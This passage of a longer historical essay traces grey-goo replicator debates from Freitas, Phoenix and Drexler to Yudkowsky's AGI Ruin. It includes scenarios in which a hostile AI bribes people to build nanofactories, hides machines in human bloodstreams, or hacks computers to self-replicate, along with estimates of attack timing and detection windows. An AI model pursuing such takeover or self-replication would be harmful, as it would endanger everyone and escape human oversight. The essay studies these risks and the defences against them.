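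Phoenix and Drexler did not include Freitas in their reference list. Phoenix knew the ecophagy paper, since he had commented on a draft, and in 2002 he and Freitas had published a 139-page design for a robotic replacement for human blood. He and Drexler probably left Freitas out because their argument did not need his results. Freitas had calculated how fast replicators could spread once released. Phoenix and Drexler argued that the industry had no reason to build them, which would be true however fast they could spread.

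The centre's own writing was closer to Freitas. Its passage in Freitas and Merkle's book singles out "atmospheric and oceanic goos" as especially hard to clean up, which matches his grey dust and grey plankton. The passage cites his paper there, but the reference number belongs to the book's bibliography, so Freitas and Merkle may have added the citation themselves.

Phoenix and Drexler considered non-replicating weapons the greater danger. A factory that can make almost anything cheaply can make weapons in unprecedented quantities, which could lead to an arms race or a war. Such weapons would be easier to build than replicators, and governments would pay for them. Yudkowsky had made the same point in his reply to Freitas's paper in May 2000, and Gubrud had presented his work on nanotechnology and international security at the Foresight Institute's fifth conference on molecular nanotechnology.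 Phoenix and Drexler published the argument in a physics journal, and Drexler was the one who had introduced the idea of grey goo.

Phoenix and Drexler's case against replicators rests on incentives, so it is weaker for people who want destruction for its own sake. Their abstract admits that someone could build such machines "with great difficulty and little incentive". Phoenix's centre thought grey goo had almost no military or commercial value but might serve for blackmail, and it worried about hobbyists like those who release computer viruses. If even one such person succeeded, the speed of ecophagy and the time available to respond would matter again, and Phoenix and Drexler's argument offers no way to estimate either.

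### "Partially echoed"

Freitas and Merkle agreed that manufacturing did not need free-range replicators, and called this well known. But they objected that someone might still build such machines even if they are, in Phoenix and Drexler's words, "undesirable, inefficient and unnecessary". They therefore wanted the most dangerous systems banned and the rest regulated. Freitas and Merkle wrote that this solution was "first explicitly proposed by Freitas" in 2000 and "later partially echoed by Phoenix and Drexler". Their footnotes print both proposals for comparison.

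Freitas had asked for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with nonbiological foraging replicators. Phoenix and Drexler thought it possible and right to outlaw "anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine". Both proposals would forbid machines that can sustain themselves on what they find in the environment, but allow other molecular manufacturing to continue. Freitas made his proposal first, and Phoenix had read a draft of it, so Phoenix could have taken the idea from him.

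There is no further evidence that the 2004 paper echoed Freitas. The Foresight Guidelines had already ruled out free-range replicators, and he was one of several people who distinguished safe systems from dangerous ones. Because the guidelines were voluntary, he may well have been the first to propose an international moratorium. He wanted one because someone might build the machines before defences existed, whereas Phoenix and Drexler thought a prohibition would not harm industry, since the machines had no useful purpose. The proposals do overlap "partially", but "echoed" implies that Phoenix and Drexler drew on Freitas, which neither the wording nor the reference list of their paper confirms.

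### The headlines of June 2004

The Institute of Physics press release and the BBC's headline both made Drexler's paper sound like a recantation. The release began by saying that the paper "admits" that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines, and the BBC's headline was "Nanotech guru turns back on 'goo'".

Drexler (2004) complained a week later in Times Higher Education, in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, that the coverage was sometimes incoherent. The *Sydney Morning Herald* had reported him as believing there was "nothing to fear from nanotechnology" and, two sentences later, as warning of powerful non-replicating weapons. He called grey goo "an obsolete distraction" but maintained that physical law does not forbid it and that it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits of nanotechnology without the risks. Researchers had begun to discard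 small self-replicating systems more than a decade before the newspapers reported the change, he wrote, and his technical book *Nanosystems* had described the newer approach in 1992.

Drexler's regrets were mostly about presentation. He would have chosen a less catchy name than "grey goo" and started sooner to describe desktop factories, with a fan and small rubber feet, instead of swarms of "nanobugs". He also thought the scare had led other scientists to deny that molecular manufacturing was possible, to keep their own unrelated work from being associated with grey goo.

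Drexler's assurance in the press release that nobody could build runaway replicators "with today's nanotechnology toolset" was weaker than it sounded, because nobody could build a nanofactory with it either. The two press releases and Drexler's article don't mention Freitas, although his calculation of how fast grey goo could spread might have seemed an obvious thing to offer a worried public.

### NanoShield and thermal censorship

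Freitas continued to work on defence, and in 2006 he and Michael Vassar wrote the NanoShield proposal for the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes protection against existential risks. The proposal responded in part to Freitas's ecophagy paper. Its opening nevertheless describes biological weapons and new diseases as probably the most immediate danger, and refers readers to the foundation's separate programme against them.

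Freitas then questioned his 2000 assumption that a replicator could build itself reliably at ordinary temperatures, in *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship"*. The paper starts from computer simulations of the reactions that would build diamond structures atom by atom. These reactions appeared extremely reliable at about 80 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, but at room temperature, around 300 kelvin, several critical steps seemed to have competing reactions that would misplace an atom or bond it incorrectly.

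A mistake in assembly would be permanent, and each step depends on the ones before it. Freitas argued that a microscopic replicator has no room for error-checking at every step or for many spare production lines. His smallest machine has about 70 million atoms. If each had to be placed separately and correctly, an error rate of one in a billion would spoil about 7% of the copies, and a rate of one in ten million would spoil more than 99.9%. A nanofactory could avoid these errors with a small internal refrigerator and join the finished parts at room temperature.

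This would be a much stronger barrier than the thermal limit, which slows replicators down but does not stop them. It would also strengthen Phoenix and Drexler's distinction between factories and free-ranging replicators, because only the factories would work. But the argument applies only to machines built by these diamond-forming reactions. Living cells copy themselves at room temperature with a different chemistry, and Freitas's grey lichens would be made mostly of materials other than carbon.

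In January 2008 the Lifeboat Foundation started a fund for the study, for which Freitas had requested $30,000 over two years. The foundation's *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008) described his evidence as preliminary and conceded that orbiting laser platforms would have to wait. The full title of Freitas's proposal refers to "the Existential Ecophagic Risk", which combines Bostrom's adjective with Freitas's own and shows how the vocabulary had merged by then.

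### Borrowed figures and expert guesses

Hughes argued for global regulation of dangerous technologies, and Freitas and Merkle had quoted him in 2004 as an ally against relinquishment. In his 2007 essay, Hughes cited Freitas for an estimate that nanobots could eat the Earth's biomass "in about one week", and then for the finding that they would probably starve, burn up or grow slowly enough for people to respond.

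Freitas did not estimate in his paper that machines could consume the biosphere in a week. The nearest figure is an entry of 5×10⁵ seconds, or about six days, in the thermal table. It applies only to the last doubling, and only to machines that use a hundredth of the energy Freitas thought likely. Hughes also wrote that nanotechnologists had "demonstrated" the reassuring part, which is too strong a word for a calculation so sensitive to its inputs.

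Kurzweil (2006) thought ordinary grey goo would spread slowly enough for people to see it and deal with it. His "real nightmare" was an attack in two stages. Nanobots would first spread unnoticed through the biosphere, using one in a thousand trillion of its carbon atoms, and then at a signal start replicating everywhere at once. Freitas had also described a two-stage attack, but in his version the machines stop copying themselves before they begin to destroy. Kurzweil's scenario is closer to Freitas's calculation for release at many sites, in which the machines don't need a month to travel around the globe. This resemblance alone does not establish that Kurzweil got the idea from Freitas.

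Freitas's figures can be used to test Kurzweil's scenario. If Kurzweil meant the carbon in living things, the hidden machines would weigh about a kilogram worldwide. With a replication time of 100 seconds, they could grow to 5×10¹⁰ kg in about 40 minutes. In Freitas's 300-kelvin case, heat begins to slow them at that mass. The rest of the growth would still take about seven months at the energy requirement Freitas preferred. Kurzweil's attackers would therefore avoid the delay of travel but not the thermal limit.

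By 2008 specialists in catastrophic risk were treating molecular manufacturing as a separate subject. Phoenix and Treder (2008) wrote *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk* as a chapter for a volume that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. They said that most of what people called nanotechnology posed no significant global catastrophic risk, but that molecular manufacturing might pose several risks "of global scope and high probability".

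In July of that year, participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford estimated the chances of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the median answers, some of which were these:

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
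| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

The median respondent thought extinction by nanotechnology weapons ten times as likely as extinction by a nanotechnology accident. Bostrom had ranked the two risks in the same order six years earlier, but this is weak confirmation, because people who attend such a conference may well have read him. Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a grain of salt". They had left out blank answers, some of which might have meant zero, and they expected several biases to affect the rest. The survey also did not distinguish weapons that replicate from those that do not, so the 5% estimate for weapons could refer to Bostrom's malicious nanobots, to Phoenix and Drexler's mass-produced arms, or to both.

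## Replicators as a model for AI and other technologies, since 2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had commented on a draft of Freitas's ecophagy paper, argued in the same 2008 volume in which Phoenix and Treder discussed molecular manufacturing that a sufficiently powerful artificial intelligence might quickly develop molecular nanotechnology. The Oxford survey had listed nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI as separate risks, but in Yudkowsky's argument the AI would produce the nanotechnology. By 2022 he was describing machines that closely resemble Freitas's.

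### From grey dust to "diamondoid bacteria"

By about 2013 Yudkowsky had sketched a route such an AI might take. It would work out how proteins fold, email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and use the proteins as an artificial counterpart of the ribosome. That device would make better machines, which would make still better ones, until the AI could arrange atoms as it liked. Yudkowsky ended the scenario there because he thought what came next hardly mattered from a human point of view.

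He went further in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's or broader, to kill everyone. In this version the AI bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins, which form a simple nanofactory. The nanofactory then builds "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines of diamond-like material. Both authors use the abbreviation CHON for carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and the resemblance extends to most of the scenario:

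| | Freitas (2000) | Yudkowsky (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Sunlight | Sunlight |
| Material | CHON from the air | CHON from the air |
| Fast travel | Machines join into larger flying bodies | Machines join into miniature rockets or jets |
| Attack | Multiply in secret, then stop copying and destroy | Hide in human bloodstreams, then strike on a timer |
| Origin | Long, deliberate human effort, or artificial-life experiments | A hostile AI |
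| Defence | Monitoring and prepared robots | None |

The method of travel is a less obvious idea than solar power or secret attack, which might occur to anyone who believes in tiny machines. Freitas suggested that sophisticated machines might join together to escape the drag that slows a single tiny flyer, and so reach 100 to 1,000 metres a second. By his formula, this would cut the time needed to cover the globe from about a month to somewhere between six hours and three days. Yudkowsky's machines join together for the same purpose, but they ride the jet stream, which Freitas had left out of his estimate.

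The machines in *AGI Ruin* that live on sunlight and atmospheric CHON very probably come from Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*. *AGI Ruin* does not name Freitas, but Yudkowsky had argued about these same airborne machines in 2000. In a 2023 online discussion, one participant called them Yudkowsky's own idea, but withdrew the claim after another replied that they came from Freitas's paper, which Yudkowsky had cited in this context before. Freitas, in turn, cited a personal communication from Merkle for the grey-dust scenario and credited the word "aerovore" to the nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall. The phrase "diamondoid bacteria" seems to be Yudkowsky's, and its earliest known use is in a September 2021 tweet of his.

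Freitas used the physics to set upper limits on how fast replicators could spread, because he wanted to show that people would have time to respond. Yudkowsky uses it for the opposite purpose, calling nanotechnology a "lower bound" on what a powerful intelligence could do. He means that if machines already analysed on paper would be enough to kill everyone, it doesn't matter that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would invent.

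### What happened to the defence

Freitas had proposed a defence against machines hidden in the body. About 10¹¹ monitoring robots, with a total volume of a tenth of a cubic centimetre, would circulate in each person and inspect every cell once a day. If a milligram of attackers were present, the monitors would find one of them within about a millisecond. *AGI Ruin* mentions no such defence, but Yudkowsky had questioned it in his message of May 2000, asking why the attackers could not "detect the sentrybots and hide".

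Yudkowsky has a stronger reason to leave out the defence. In his scenario the AI has the world's only nanofactory, so Freitas's well-stocked, equally matched defenders do not exist, and nobody has monitors in the bloodstream or nets ready to launch. Detection then helps only if people can respond with the tools they already have.

By Freitas's figures, there might be little time to respond. Yudkowsky imagines everyone dying within the same second. Killing eight billion people at Freitas's 40 grams of machines per person would require about 320,000 tonnes. Grey dust growing from one machine could reach that mass in about 1.8 days, ignoring travel time. That mass is less than a tenth of what would dim the sun by 1%, so the attackers would have enough machines about two hours before existing instruments detected the dust. The better dust monitors that Freitas hoped for would detect it almost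 nine hours before that.

Getting the machines into people would be harder. Freitas estimated that when the sun had dimmed by 1%, a person's lungs would hold about 10,000 of them, or roughly two billionths of a gram. The rest would have to actively enter the body or grow inside it. At 100 MJ/kg, growing 40 grams would release 4 MJ, enough to warm a 70-kilogram person by about 18 °C if none of the heat escaped. To avoid giving their hosts a severe fever, the machines would have to grow slowly or use much less energy. Machines that released a poison might need far less than 40 grams, which is Freitas's figure for machines that kill by drilling through a tenth of the body's tissue.

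The possibility of a hostile AI also weakens Phoenix and Drexler's case that there is no good reason to build free-range replicators. Manufacturers do not need them, but an AI acting without human help might. Yudkowsky presents nanotechnology as a way for the AI to become "independent of human infrastructure". AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, objected that an AI which suddenly killed everyone in something like today's society would probably doom itself too. This is a good objection if the AI has only a weapon, because power stations and chip factories depend on people. Yudkowsky's AI would need machines that could do all the work those people do, which is much more than Freitas's replicators had to do.

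*AGI Ruin* also describes something close to an active shield. Yudkowsky argues that the first people to control a powerful AI would have to use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example is nanomachines that find and burn all the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. He says he does not advocate this and offers it only to indicate how powerful the AI would have to be. Such machines would have to operate "in an incredibly complicated open environment", which he thinks would make them needlessly hard to control. Joy had objected to Drexler's shield partly because it might attack what it was meant to protect, and these machines would pose a similar danger.

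### Which technology should come first

If AI could create nanotechnology and nanotechnology could speed up AI, the order in which they arrive matters. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, reported that Bostrom still wanted AI to come first in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, because AI could reduce the risks of nanotechnology. They replied that his preference assumes nanotechnology would otherwise do more harm than good. They thought it might well be beneficial overall, mainly because it could help to stop climate change and make nuclear weapons less attractive.

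Umbrello and Baum did see a danger that molecular manufacturing could produce faster computers, and that an AI running on them might improve itself so quickly that people would have little time to train it to behave well. This resembles Freitas's concern with the time between the first warning and the point when it is too late to act, though Umbrello and Baum do not make the comparison.

They cite Freitas for his work on medicine and on the wider effects of nanotechnology. Their formula for the technology's total value adds up material wealth, the environment, military affairs, surveillance, AI, space travel and "other factors". By 2018, then, researchers who worked on catastrophic risk and knew Freitas's writing could assess the technology without including a separate term for grey goo.

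### Could anyone build them?

Freitas and Merkle spent years investigating whether diamond-like machines were possible. Their Nanofactory Collaboration, begun in the early 2000s, studied diamond mechanosynthesis, in which a tool pushes atoms into position and makes them bond there. The collaboration planned to place individual atoms on diamond, then build complex parts, then run many tools at once, and to have nanofactories on the market by 2030.

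One of the tools they simulated holds a pair of carbon atoms on a tip that ends in germanium. An operator lowers the tip until the pair bonds to a diamond surface, then pulls the tip away. Because the pair is then bonded to both the tip and the surface, pulling can tear it off the surface again. In one set of simulations this tool failed four times out of five, but in a later, more advanced set it succeeded every time. Two tools could also fuse if their tips met.

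The experiments did not get as far as testing the tool. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had criticized Drexler's ideas, began work on the problem in 2008. After ten months his team had only a few poorly resolved images of the diamond surface, so they switched to silicon, where they used a probe to operate a tiny mechanical switch. In 2023 Moriarty said nobody had yet used such probes to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. Each of the two arms on Freitas's smallest replicator would have to place a million atoms a second.

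A computational physicist who reviewed this history in 2023 guessed that molecular nanotechnology was at least 60 years away at the pace of research then, if it was possible at all. Past forecasts had been far too optimistic, including one from 1999 in which Yudkowsky expected it by 2010. But the estimate has little bearing on his scenario, in which an AI much more capable than people does the research. The physicist argued that such an AI would still need experiments, so it would have to work at the pace of human laboratories or wait for people to build automated ones.

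This answer returns to early detection, but at an earlier stage. Freitas looked for heat or dust from replicators that already existed. The physicist thought people would have a good chance of noticing the AI while it was still trying to make the first one. If that takes years of laboratory work, people would have more time to notice than the few hours that grey dust allows. Yudkowsky's scenario requires the AI to get most of the design right without such work.

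*grey goo is unlikely* (2023), by the blogger bhauth, made the more fundamental objection that a replicator that solved all its chemical problems would end up much like a living cell. bhauth argued that driving many different reactions selectively requires flexible molecules like enzymes, which change shape as they work. Enzymes need water and moderate temperatures. In a dry machine, the small parts would stick together, and a vacuum would be too hard to maintain against leaks. Building diamond also requires highly reactive chemicals, which would destroy anything resembling an enzyme. Carbon atoms can't be removed from diamond at low temperature, so a machine with a diamond shell would have difficulty opening up to reproduce.

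If bhauth is right, replicators could not achieve the 100-second replication time that Freitas assumed, and the fastest would be about as fast as bacteria, which need at least 15 to 20 minutes. Freitas had doubted that early nanotechnology would use energy much more efficiently than enzymes do, yet he assumed machines that could copy themselves about ten times as fast as a bacterium.

bhauth's case is weak in that it rejects possible designs one at a time. One commenter complained that it often assumes there is only one way to solve a problem and then objects to that way, without considering several changes made together. Another asked about the simulated tools for diamond, which do not resemble enzymes, and the answer was that they need a high vacuum. This requirement is a serious difficulty for a microscopic machine, but less obviously for a factory, where Phoenix and Drexler had already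 wanted to keep the manufacturing.

### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky responded partly by changing his terms. He said he now mostly spoke of "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people worry that nobody knew how to build diamond atom by atom. Covalent bonds are strong bonds in which atoms share electrons. The physicist pointed out that ordinary bacteria are full of them, since they link the atoms in every protein chain. Weaker forces help the chain fold into shape, and they are also useful because an enzyme has to release what it has made.

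Yudkowsky accepted part of this and withdrew his statement that biology relies on weak bonds, because lignin, which stiffens wood, is a counterexample. But he maintained that designed machines could be much stronger than cells and could easily tear them apart. He argued that evolution had not produced such machines because it proceeds by small mutations, which makes some physically possible designs, such as freely rotating wheels, very hard to reach.

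The blogger answered in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* that "strong" can mean several things. A large diamond crystal withstands impact less well than some protein materials, and badly joined diamond grains could crumble like sand. These corrections are fair, but they don't settle whether a superintelligence could design something deadlier than a bacterium. One defender of Yudkowsky's scenario guessed that there was about a 50% chance that superintelligent AIs would produce some very powerful kind of nanofactory, but only about a 5% chance that it would be diamond-like. Much of the dispute about diamond therefore concerns a detail the argument doesn't need.

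Bhauth did not think any of this made AI safe, and allowed that a superintelligent AI might have other plausible ways to kill most of humanity. Yudkowsky may have come to rely less on nanotechnology too. One reader who had followed Freitas and Merkle's research since the 1990s was pleased that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, no longer made exotic nanotechnology the main threat. This impression fits the "lower bound" argument, which would work equally well with any other sufficiently deadly method.

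### Robot factories

The same reader thought that an AI might use robot factories instead, and that any technology able to reproduce without people would be a great danger. A complete robotic supply chain would mine its own ore, generate its own power and make its own chips and robots. But it would be large and easy to notice, and the reader thought that if a badly designed AI had to build mines and ships first, people might get two or three chances to correct it.

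Freitas's method supports part of this. Just as a scarce element would slow his replicators, a robot economy could grow no faster than its supply of whatever was hardest to make, perhaps advanced chips. Heat would become a limit much later. His paper compares the 10¹⁶ watts needed to warm the planet by 4 °C with the 10¹³ or so that people were using in 2000. Factories that started out using as much power as all of humanity would have to double ten times to reach that limit.

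People would notice the robot factories long before then, but might not want to stop them. Everyone would have a reason to fight a cloud of grey dust, but the factories would have owners, customers and governments that wanted more of them. An AI with hostile aims would have good reason to keep those people happy until it no longer needed them. The surveillance satellites Freitas proposed could easily find the factories, but they could not detect what the AI intended to do with them.

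### Mirror bacteria

Since 2024, biologists have warned about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss mirror bacteria. A commenter asked bhauth whether the warnings undermined the case against grey goo, since evolution seems to have left some kinds of life untried. Bhauth replied that the two concerns were very different, because a mirror bacterium would not be more capable or efficient than an ordinary one, only "maybe harder for immune systems to deal with".

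The comparison with Freitas's replicators supports this. A mirror bacterium could grow no faster than ordinary bacteria, and probably more slowly, because the molecules in much of its food would have the wrong shape. It could also run short of minerals. Freitas and bhauth both mention that a lack of iron often limits the growth of microscopic life, and a mirror organism would presumably need iron too.

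But slow growth would be less reassuring than it is for grey goo. A replicator that eats the biosphere has to reach an enormous mass, and it produces heat that satellites can detect as it grows. An infection can kill while the organisms causing it weigh almost nothing, and they would give off no more heat than the bacteria around them. Finding them would require something like the direct sampling of soil and seawater that Freitas recommended, with tests designed to recognise mirror molecules.

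Freitas briefly considered dangerous organisms, mentioning that mutations might produce "a limited form of 'green goo'", a living counterpart of grey goo, but his moratorium did not cover biological work. Bhauth was not very worried about mirror life but saw no real benefit in trying to make it, and recommended leaving it alone. Freitas had proposed something similar for foraging replicators, although bhauth did not refer to him here.

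### Software that copies itself

Computer programs already copy themselves, and in 2000 Yudkowsky compared the defence against nanomachines to computer security. His *AGI Ruin* includes an AI that breaks into other computers and uses them to build something smarter than itself. Freitas's limits give little protection against this because they apply to machines that have to be manufactured, whereas a program takes over a computer that somebody else has built and powered. The program needs no carbon, can cross the world in less than a second, and adds little heat if the computer was already busy.

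The program's replication time depends on how long it takes to send a copy and start it running, which could be minutes or hours for a large AI model. Growth stops when no computers are left that have enough memory and that the program can break into. Those computers are the equivalent of the biomass in Freitas's analysis, but people can change how many of them are vulnerable. Repairing the flaw that lets the program in protects most of them at once, though the supply may grow again if the program finds another flaw.

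Defenders have some of the advantages that Freitas described. They can watch for unusual network traffic and electricity use, prepare in advance, and delete a copy more easily than its makers could write one. But they have to delete every copy. Finney called the aerovores "an amazingly virulent threat" and pointed out that if Freitas's atmospheric net missed any of them, the cleaning would have to start again. A single surviving copy of a program creates the same problem, and it could stay on a disk for years without running, which would leave no activity to detect.

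The greatest difference is that an AI can become more dangerous without making any copies. Freitas's replicators multiply without changing, so their total mass is a reasonable measure of the threat. Yudkowsky's first example in *AGI Ruin* is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. The number of copies of AlphaZero during that day was no measure of how well it played.
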